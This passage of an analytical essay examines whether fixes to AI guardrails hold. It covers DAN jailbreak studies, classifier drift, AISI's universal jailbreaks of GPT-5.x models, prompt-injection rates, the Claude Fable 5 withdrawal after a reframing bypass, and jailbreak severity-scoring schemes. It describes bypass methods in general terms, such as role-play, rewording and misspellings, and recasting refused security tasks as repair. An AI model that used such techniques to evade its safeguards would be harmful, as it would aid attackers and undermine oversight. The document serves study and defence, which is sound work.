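The cases show that some important fixes failed, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Nobody knows the real rate, because companies do not publish a list of the bypasses they have fixed. News coverage could make failures look more common than they are. In a hypothetical example, companies make 1,000 fixes and 100 of them fail. If reporters cover half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, readers will see 50 stories about failed fixes and 18 about successful ones. Nearly three quarters of the stories would describe failures, although 90% of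 the fixes held.

Stories about failures also contain some evidence of guardrails that held. Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Grok's behaviour was therefore a choice, or at least an avoidable weakness, since its competitors had already solved this version of the problem. But Mindgard had known a working bypass for ChatGPT since January 1, two weeks before Reuters began. ChatGPT's guardrails stopped simple requests but not a persistent specialist, so either result alone would have been misleading.

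The Guardian later tested how chatbots edit clothing, using an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes the experiment, which was published on October 1. ChatGPT and Grok both removed the hijab. Gemini at first refused, but showed the woman with her hair uncovered after the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. Tech Times UK headlined its article *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026).

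Grok's refusal suggests that it had become stricter since January about plain requests to undress someone, but the evidence is weak because the test involved few requests and the woman was not real. Grok also offered a "less explicit version", in which underwear might replace the dress. The Guardian's test doesn't show whether Grok would make the same offer for a photograph of a real person. If it would, it would be proposing the kind of edit that X had said Grok's account would no longer allow.

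Small samples can also make a company's product look safer than it is. If ChatGPT had refused all 98 of Reuters' prompts, the true success rate of such prompts could still have been as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Across millions of users, that rate would mean many victims.

A fairer estimate would need a list of fixes drawn up before anyone knows which ones held. Each company could register every image bypass it patches, with the date and general type of attack, and an outside group could retest a random sample after one, three and six months. The group would publish every result, with the number of attempts. If most sampled fixes still blocked new variants after six months, the ChatGPT and Grok cases would look like exceptions. If most did not, Mindgard's doubts about such fixes would apply well beyond the cases it chose to publicise.

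## What happened after fixes to chatbots

Researchers can study fixes to chatbots more directly than fixes to image generators. OpenAI has offered developers dated versions of its language models, so researchers could test the same jailbreaks on older and newer versions. These tests show that a new version can block most of the jailbreaks in circulation, but that the version after it can be weaker again.

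### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

In the best-known early jailbreaks, users told ChatGPT to play an AI that had no rules. They called this character "Do Anything Now", or DAN, and shared versions of the prompt on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most shared only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

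The researchers chose 55 prompts from the 11 main families of related jailbreaks. They attached each prompt to 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and sent every combination five times. With these jailbreaks, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time on average. Without any jailbreak it answered 41% of the time, because it usually answered questions on some of the subjects, such as legal advice and political campaigning. The effect was clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

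Five of the jailbreak prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. This doesn't show that the oldest prompt worked for that whole period, or that OpenAI had tried to block it and failed.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answers without a jailbreak | Answers with a jailbreak, on average | Answers with the most effective jailbreak |
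|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version was hardly any stronger, but the November version blocked most of the jailbreaks. It was also much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak attached than the same question on its own. The model refused even to add one and one when the researchers asked using the blocked jailbreaks. It seems to have learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the request. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

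A guardrail of this kind is likely to be weaker against variants. Automatic rewording and deliberate misspellings raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. The fix protected well against the prompts in circulation, and even the most effective rewording method undid only about half of the improvement in the average rate.

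It also missed some less popular jailbreaks. Among 129 prompts from smaller families, the average success rate fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. A company that tests only the most widely shared jailbreaks could overlook these.

### Gains that the next version lost

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is a longer comparison that also includes the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It covers successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, all tested with three automated jailbreaking methods. One method randomly changes jailbreaks written by people. The other two use a language model to write a jailbreak and try again based on the target's answer. Because these attacks adapt to each version, they are a harder test than replaying old prompts.

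Of the three GPT-3.5 versions tested, the one from November 2023 refused the most, and the next, from January 2024, refused less. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI moved developers who had not chosen a dated version straight from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one, so they never received the November version by default.

The November version scored only 19% on the simple task of judging whether a piece of text was positive or negative, while the other two versions scored 74% and 87%. It often failed to follow the instructions for formatting its answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems contributed to the poor results, but OpenAI has not explained them. If Liu and colleagues are right, OpenAI may have accepted weaker protection in the next version in return for a more useful model.

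GPT-4's robustness also changed unevenly between versions. The January 2024 version resisted all three attacks best. The next version, from April, was the weakest against one attack, and the June 2023 version, the default, was the weakest against the other two. GPT-4o improved more steadily, and its last version in the study refused more jailbreaks than the earlier ones. Among the smallest Llama models, the chat version of Llama 3 resisted two attacks better than the chat version of Llama 2 did, but resisted the third less well. Upgrades to Qwen often didn't make it more robust either.

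The study also reports how far each model's performance drops under attack. For jailbreaks, the formula is:

drop = (refusal rate without attack − refusal rate under attack) ÷ refusal rate without attack

A small drop in the refusal rate can be misleading. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused only 53.7% of forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak, so it had less protection to lose. A model whose refusal rate fell from 54% to 50% would have a relative drop of 7%, while one that fell from 90% to 70% would have a relative drop of 22% but still refuse far more questions.

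Developers also change models without giving them a new version name. Liu and colleagues ran weekly tests for the effects of such changes, but these measured only text classification errors. They can't show whether an unannounced update made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 more or less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Classifiers that go out of date

A company can update a separate classifier without waiting for the next version of its model. Shen and colleagues tested three filters available in 2023 against the jailbreaks they had collected. The most effective, OpenAI's moderation tool, reduced the jailbreaks' average success rate by only 9 percentage points.

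Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how quickly a classifier goes out of date and whether regular retraining can prevent this. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers simulated traffic by drawing ten for each day from a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. They took another 900 from Shen and colleagues' collection after checking the labels.

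A classifier trained only on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

The researchers then tried retraining the classifier every week on its own judgements. The current classifier labelled that week's new prompts as harmless or as jailbreaks, and the researchers added them to the training data for the next classifier without correcting the labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels from people worked no better, so a company could keep such a classifier up to date at little cost.

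The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, and each new one resembled something the classifier could already detect. But the simulation probably made the task easier than it would be on a live product. Its 3,000 or so simulated jailbreaks reused only 76 distinct prompts, each about 40 times on average, with a different forbidden request each time. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to evade it. The result shows that weekly retraining can keep up with the jailbreaks people copy from one another, but the simulation did not test it against an expert trying to beat the classifier.

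Entirely new techniques are a particular problem for this method, because if the classifier labels one as harmless, the next round of training will reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second check based on what a prompt does. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then attaches the jailbreak to ten other forbidden requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

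This check missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, so it was less accurate than the retrained classifier. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier had missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

### Old jailbreaks on new products

Jailbreaks spread between products more easily than fixes do. Most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were written for ChatGPT, but the most effective one worked 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese model.

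The same thing happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The cybersecurity company KELA reported that R1 was vulnerable to an early role-play jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT about two years earlier. OpenAI's fix was in its own models and filters, so it didn't protect DeepSeek's users. A new developer can avoid this failure with little work by training and testing against the thousands of old jailbreaks in public collections, but protecting against new jailbreaks takes more work.

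### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 AISI looked for new universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's latest models and developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. OpenAI may have blocked the jailbreak that prompted the updates, but without AISI's retest there is no outside evidence that the fix worked even against that jailbreak.

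AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, although OpenAI kept changing the system in response to AISI's reports. OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or the results of each one. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

OpenAI claims to have fixed every problem its private testing firms found, but says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI found. It doesn't report a final round in which AISI tried again and found nothing. Such a round would have been the first sign that universal jailbreaks were becoming harder for AISI to find, though it would not have proved that the system was safe.

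Most of the extra protection in GPT-5.6 came from the outer guardrails. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test where attackers could adapt over a long conversation. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also found that without these guardrails, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of how viral mutations might affect pandemic risk.

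OpenAI says its cybersecurity guardrails for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This shows that the guardrails are stricter, but not that they are harder to bypass. They also blocked some harmless activity, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

OpenAI has made clearer progress against prompt injection, particularly instructions hidden in web pages or other material the model reads. Against one set of known attacks involving web searches and software tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of attempts, GPT-5.2 57%, GPT-5.4 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91%. IT Brief UK reports that attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

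Part of this improvement came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI uses it when training its commercial models, so it can train a new model against a range of attacks, including many that no user has tried. The results are less informative about attacks that GPT-Red doesn't try.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

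OpenAI kept the outer guardrails for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, and put more work into the model's own refusals. In the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some comparisons of this kind exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which automated attackers wrote to beat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were bound to do worse on it. Suppose two equally strong models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If a test contains only prompts that beat the first model, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%.

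The test shows that Astra blocks many jailbreaks that worked on its predecessors. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not have done well on that half just by learning patterns in that attacker's prompts.

A second test used attackers that could hold a conversation with the model and change their approach after a refusal. The attackers had a set number of attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those in its training. This is stronger evidence that Astra's protection extends to variants, because the attackers could respond to whatever Astra blocked. But OpenAI designed both the attackers and the defences, and its automated search on GPT-5.6 had given more encouraging results than testing by AISI's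 experts.

Astra also became more resistant to prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's tests of forbidden content, so OpenAI's models did not continue to get worse at handling gore, as they had between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

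OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Attackers whose failed attempts get them flagged may therefore face a stricter model next time. They might avoid this by opening a new account, so the protection depends on how well OpenAI can link one person's accounts.

Despite these improvements, a small share of single attempts still succeeded in Gray Swan's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series.

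### Whether each round costs attackers more

AISI's repeated success has two possible explanations. Each patch may block one jailbreak but leave many similar ones, so finding the next takes about as long as finding the last. Alternatively, each patch may block the easier jailbreaks, so attackers need more time and skill each time.

A simple model shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a product has N undiscovered universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and a tester would need T hours on average to find any particular one. If the discoveries are independent and happen at a constant rate, finding the first takes T/N hours on average. If a patch removes k of the jailbreaks, the average becomes:

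T/(N − k)

Suppose a chatbot has 100 jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and testers take six hours on average to find the first. Removing one jailbreak adds less than four minutes to that average, removing 50 raises it to 12 hours, and removing 90 raises it to 60 hours. Real jailbreaks vary in difficulty and testers tend to find the easiest first, so even a narrow patch should add somewhat more time than calculated here.

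AISI's results so far fit the first explanation better, at least for cybersecurity. Its testers needed six hours to bypass GPT-5.5's guardrails and often only hours for GPT-5.6's, even after OpenAI had fixed earlier jailbreaks. But the testers may also have improved. OpenAI notes that many red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one model to the next. If AISI's testers have become much more skilled and still need several hours, the guardrails may have become stronger even if the time needed to bypass them hasn't changed. Real attackers can also learn from experience, but they can't watch the safety monitor's reasoning as AISI's testers could.

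The evidence that attacks have become harder comes mainly from comparisons between whole systems. AISI found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between systems, and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 made most copied jailbreaks useless. In these cases, the companies had probably changed much more than a single patch. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a large investment in guardrails makes attacks harder, but offers little support for the claim that each individual fix does.

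Better automated attackers could also make jailbreaks easier to find. IT Brief UK reports a prompt injection test in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in only 13%. A company can use such a tool to find weaknesses before launch, but an attacker with a similar tool would need fewer hours of expert work. A guardrail that once took seven hours to break could then take less effort, even if the guardrail itself were as strong as before.

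OpenAI and AISI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing, for each round, the hours to the first universal jailbreak, what the testers could see, and whether the jailbreak was a variant of one OpenAI had already fixed. Each round should include some new testers of similar skill. If the new testers needed six hours in the first round and 60 in the fourth, with the same tools and access, the fixes would clearly be making attacks harder. If they still needed about six hours and kept finding variants of earlier jailbreaks, the fixes would be blocking little more than the jailbreaks AISI had reported.

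## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over severity

ChatGPT and Grok remained available while their makers worked on fixes. But in June 2026, a reported bypass led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, three days after its launch. Officials, the company and outside experts disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and one expert who had read the evidence said it was not a bypass at all.

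### From launch to return

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had the company's strongest guardrails. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

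On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of getting past Fable 5's guardrails. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing them under export controls. President Donald Trump had approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

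The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that US export rules treat giving technology to a noncitizen as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

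On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a retrained classifier.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, for her opinion of the Amazon report. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly listed weaknesses and new code with weaknesses they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its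 answers into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a weakness before it can repair it, so the answers could also help an attacker.

Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The researchers knew about all the weaknesses in advance. Their test shows that rewording could get past the refusal, but not whether the same approach would uncover weaknesses that experts had missed.

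### The case for withdrawing the model

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, explained the administration's position in writing on X. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

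According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. This argument depends less on what Amazon obtained than on the capabilities the guardrails were blocking. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos, which can find several weaknesses and combine them into an attack without human help. An easy bypass within three days was a reason to suspect there were others.

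Officials also had some independent grounds for doubt. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably regarded the institute's as narrower.

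The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer guardrails to bypass and went only to trusted partners. A faulty guardrail on Fable 5 does not explain that wider scope, which makes more sense if officials regarded the model's abilities as the threat. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

### The case for leaving it on sale

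Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic published these results on June 30. It had made the same general argument to officials on June 12, but they may not have had the detailed comparison when they decided.

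Moussouris went further, writing that defenders need an AI model to repair code, explain the repair and test it, and that helping them do so "is not a guardrail bypass". She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, including Moussouris. She says the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is evidence of what experts thought about AI and cybersecurity in general, not about this bypass.

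Anthropic's own rules partly settle whether it was a bypass. The rules, published after the relaunch, divide cybersecurity work into four groups. Repairing simple or already identified weaknesses is benign. Finding weaknesses that other tools can find is low-risk, although the classifiers block much of it as part of the safety margin. Writing exploits and finding weaknesses that other widely available models cannot find are high-risk, and Fable 5 should block both. The fourth group, which includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, is prohibited.

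Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the benign and low-risk groups, which supports Moussouris. But it seems the guardrails should have stopped the exploit demonstration, which would make it a bypass even if it gave attackers nothing new.

### Legal criticism of the order

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses this power to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, but had never used it as broadly as in this order, which applied to every foreign national in the world.

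Just Security also asks why the government singled out Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some people suspected that the order was a further punishment. Commerce could have answered them by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same weakness. None of this shows that the order was unlawful, but a company cannot easily comply with a demand for a fix without knowing what would count as one.

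Moussouris's objection comes from experience. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" broad enough to cover defenders who shared information about weaknesses. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for these defenders.

### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that measures survival at prompt level. The company adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Its announcement includes no results for variants of the technique or for other ways of getting the same output. It also omits the number of attempts and how much false positives increased, so readers can't weigh the improvement against the additional false positives.

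Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same weaknesses and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 has its own guardrails that stop these requests, an attacker could still get the output from it. The patch would then protect the public only where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 could not. That may be reason enough for the patch, but Amazon's examples were not such cases.

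In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the patch had done the damage she predicted. She said that routine debugging requests now triggered the guardrails and went to a weaker model, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5. She gave no measurements, and Fable 5.1 reduced false positives in September, which suggests that some of the damage was temporary.

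Outside tests of the guardrails were favourable but did not examine the patch closely. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the guardrails from before and after the patch and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is fair, the department's own testers thought highly of the guardrails whose failure had led to its order. FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after the relaunch, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But a guardrail can resist universal jailbreaks and still fail against variants of a narrow one.

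An outside team could settle the matter by testing both versions of the classifier on many variants of Amazon's technique and a large set of ordinary repair requests.

### The argument over marginal harm

Anthropic's defence depends on marginal harm, the extra harm a bypass makes possible beyond what people could already do. If anyone can get the same output from a model that is already public, withdrawing Fable 5 inconveniences its users and hardly hinders an attacker. The open letter made the same point, saying that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Anthropic also used this reasoning to reject a separate jailbreak claim. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

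The result depends on the baseline. Amazon's technique helped an attacker considerably compared with having no AI, but apparently not at all compared with having GPT-5.5. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. Comparing a model with its rivals is realistic, because attackers can switch between them. But if five companies sell models with the same weakness, each can conclude that its own model adds no harm because the other four are available. All five may then leave the weakness in place, even though fixing it in every model would hinder attackers.

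Easy test cases can also hide a difference between models. Suppose a program has 20 weaknesses. Every model can find 15 of them, but only Fable 5 can find the other five. A test that used only the 15 would show no marginal harm. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what Amazon obtained, not what the technique could have obtained from harder code.

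An experiment could settle most of this disagreement. Testers would prepare code with unpublished weaknesses, ranging from easy to very hard to find, and give it to several public models, to Mythos 5, and to Fable 5 with Amazon's technique applied. If Fable 5 found weaknesses that only Mythos 5 could also find, the administration's fear would have been justified. If it found no more than the public models, Anthropic would have been right that the bypass added little. Fable 5 would need the guardrails it had on June 12, because the patch now blocks the technique.

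### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have a common way to rate flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal for scoring jailbreaks on it. The company is working on the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft after the relaunch. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

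| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it | Existing tools offer the same thing, or an expert has to separate good answers from bad ones |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | The technique works on only one weakness, which scores 0 |
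| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the attacker needs little skill with language models | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

A reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other factors.

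Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can never lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

The floor compensates for a weakness in adding the scores. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, though the first might give an attacker expert-level help with a catastrophic attack and the second might be a minor nuisance. A reviewer can raise the first one's rating, but the rating then depends on judgement, which the formula was meant to make more consistent.

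Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, so the reviewer would have gone on to score the other three axes. The reviewer could also have raised the result, because Anthropic lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that may need a response by itself.

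Now suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell today. Every security scanner can detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases, but public tools have improved. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an AI cybersecurity capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice later.

A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the reviewer used for comparison. The moving baseline also gives companies an incentive to leave a serious jailbreak unfixed, because its rating can fall as rival models catch up. Publishing the original rating alongside any later one would stop a company from presenting the fall as a repair.

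Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and receive CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and public within days.

### Rival ways of scoring

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula that would treat the same technique differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

score = 3d + 3t + 2.5v + 1.5m

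Here d measures how dangerous the output is, t how easily the jailbreak transfers to other subjects, and v and m how many vendors and models it affects. Each runs from 0 to 1. A hypothetical jailbreak that works on every vendor's models (v and m both 1) but transfers poorly (t = 0.2) and produces almost harmless output (d = 0.1) scores 4.9. Another that works on few models (v = 0.2, m = 0.1) and transfers just as poorly, but produces the most dangerous output possible (d = 1), scores about 4.3.

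The same fact can have opposite effects on severity in the two systems. If Amazon's technique also works on many rival models, it scores higher with 0DIN because it affects more products, but lower on Anthropic's scale because attackers gain less from using Fable 5. 0DIN's approach is useful for deciding which techniques the whole industry needs to fix, but it is a poor guide to whether one company should withdraw one model.

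CNAS proposes four other axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" refers to how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it, and "diffusion" to how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth is the most useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an autonomous task. A serious cyberattack takes many steps, so depth may matter more than the number of subjects a jailbreak covers.

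According to Ferreira, the rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November is similar to CVSS. It grades a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the industry seems to be settling on the same basic approach.

### Whether a score can settle a withdrawal

Neither Anthropic's draft nor CNAS sets a severity level at which a company should withdraw its product. Even an accurate score would not settle whether to withdraw, because the score rates the known jailbreak and not the chance that the jailbreak leads to something worse.

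Suppose a model provides 10 units of benefit a day and a known bypass adds one unit of harm. The company should leave the model on sale while it works on a patch. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the bypass unlocks abilities that would cause 1,000 units of harm a day. The expected harm is 21 units a day, more than twice the benefit. Anthropic and the administration could have agreed about everything in Amazon's report and still disagreed about the probability of the larger harm.

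There are also milder responses than removing a model from sale. CNAS's list includes correcting the guardrails more broadly and limiting access to people who have verified their identity. Anthropic could, for example, have sent every request about code security to an older model for a few days. This would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else, and it would have partly met the administration's demand for a fix or a pause.

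Who scores a jailbreak may matter as much as the formula. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't stop a company from initially giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to do so. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI co-founder Gleave and others, reports that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update guardrails.

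The other parties in the Fable 5 case had interests too. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider that advised governments on security. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have made matters worse by consulting her. But she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and her account of what Amazon's researchers obtained broadly matches Anthropic's.

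CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and assess its severity. Government testers can work with dangerous material that most outsiders can't see, and they have no product to protect. But they answer to political appointees, so they should publish their scores on each axis and their reasons unless that would help attackers.

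Any scale should also be tested to check that different people using it reach similar ratings. Company staff, government testers and independent researchers could separately score the same 30 past jailbreaks, using the same evidence. If their scores were usually within one level of each other, governments could reasonably rely on the ratings. If companies consistently rated jailbreaks of their own products as less severe than everyone else did, someone else would have to do the scoring.

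### Why the scale does not fit abusive images

Anthropic designed its scale for cyberattacks, and applying it unchanged to sexualized images of real people would give perverse results. Tools that undress people in photographs are already widely available. A reviewer who compared a new bypass with those tools would find no capability gain, stop there and rate it CJS-0. Further bypasses would become easier to dismiss as more such tools appeared.

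Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, count nonconsensual intimate imagery among the harms that AI already causes. Even a crude picture that would not impress an expert can humiliate someone if classmates recognise them. Each new picture can also harm another person, whereas attackers learn nothing new from another copy of a well-known software flaw.

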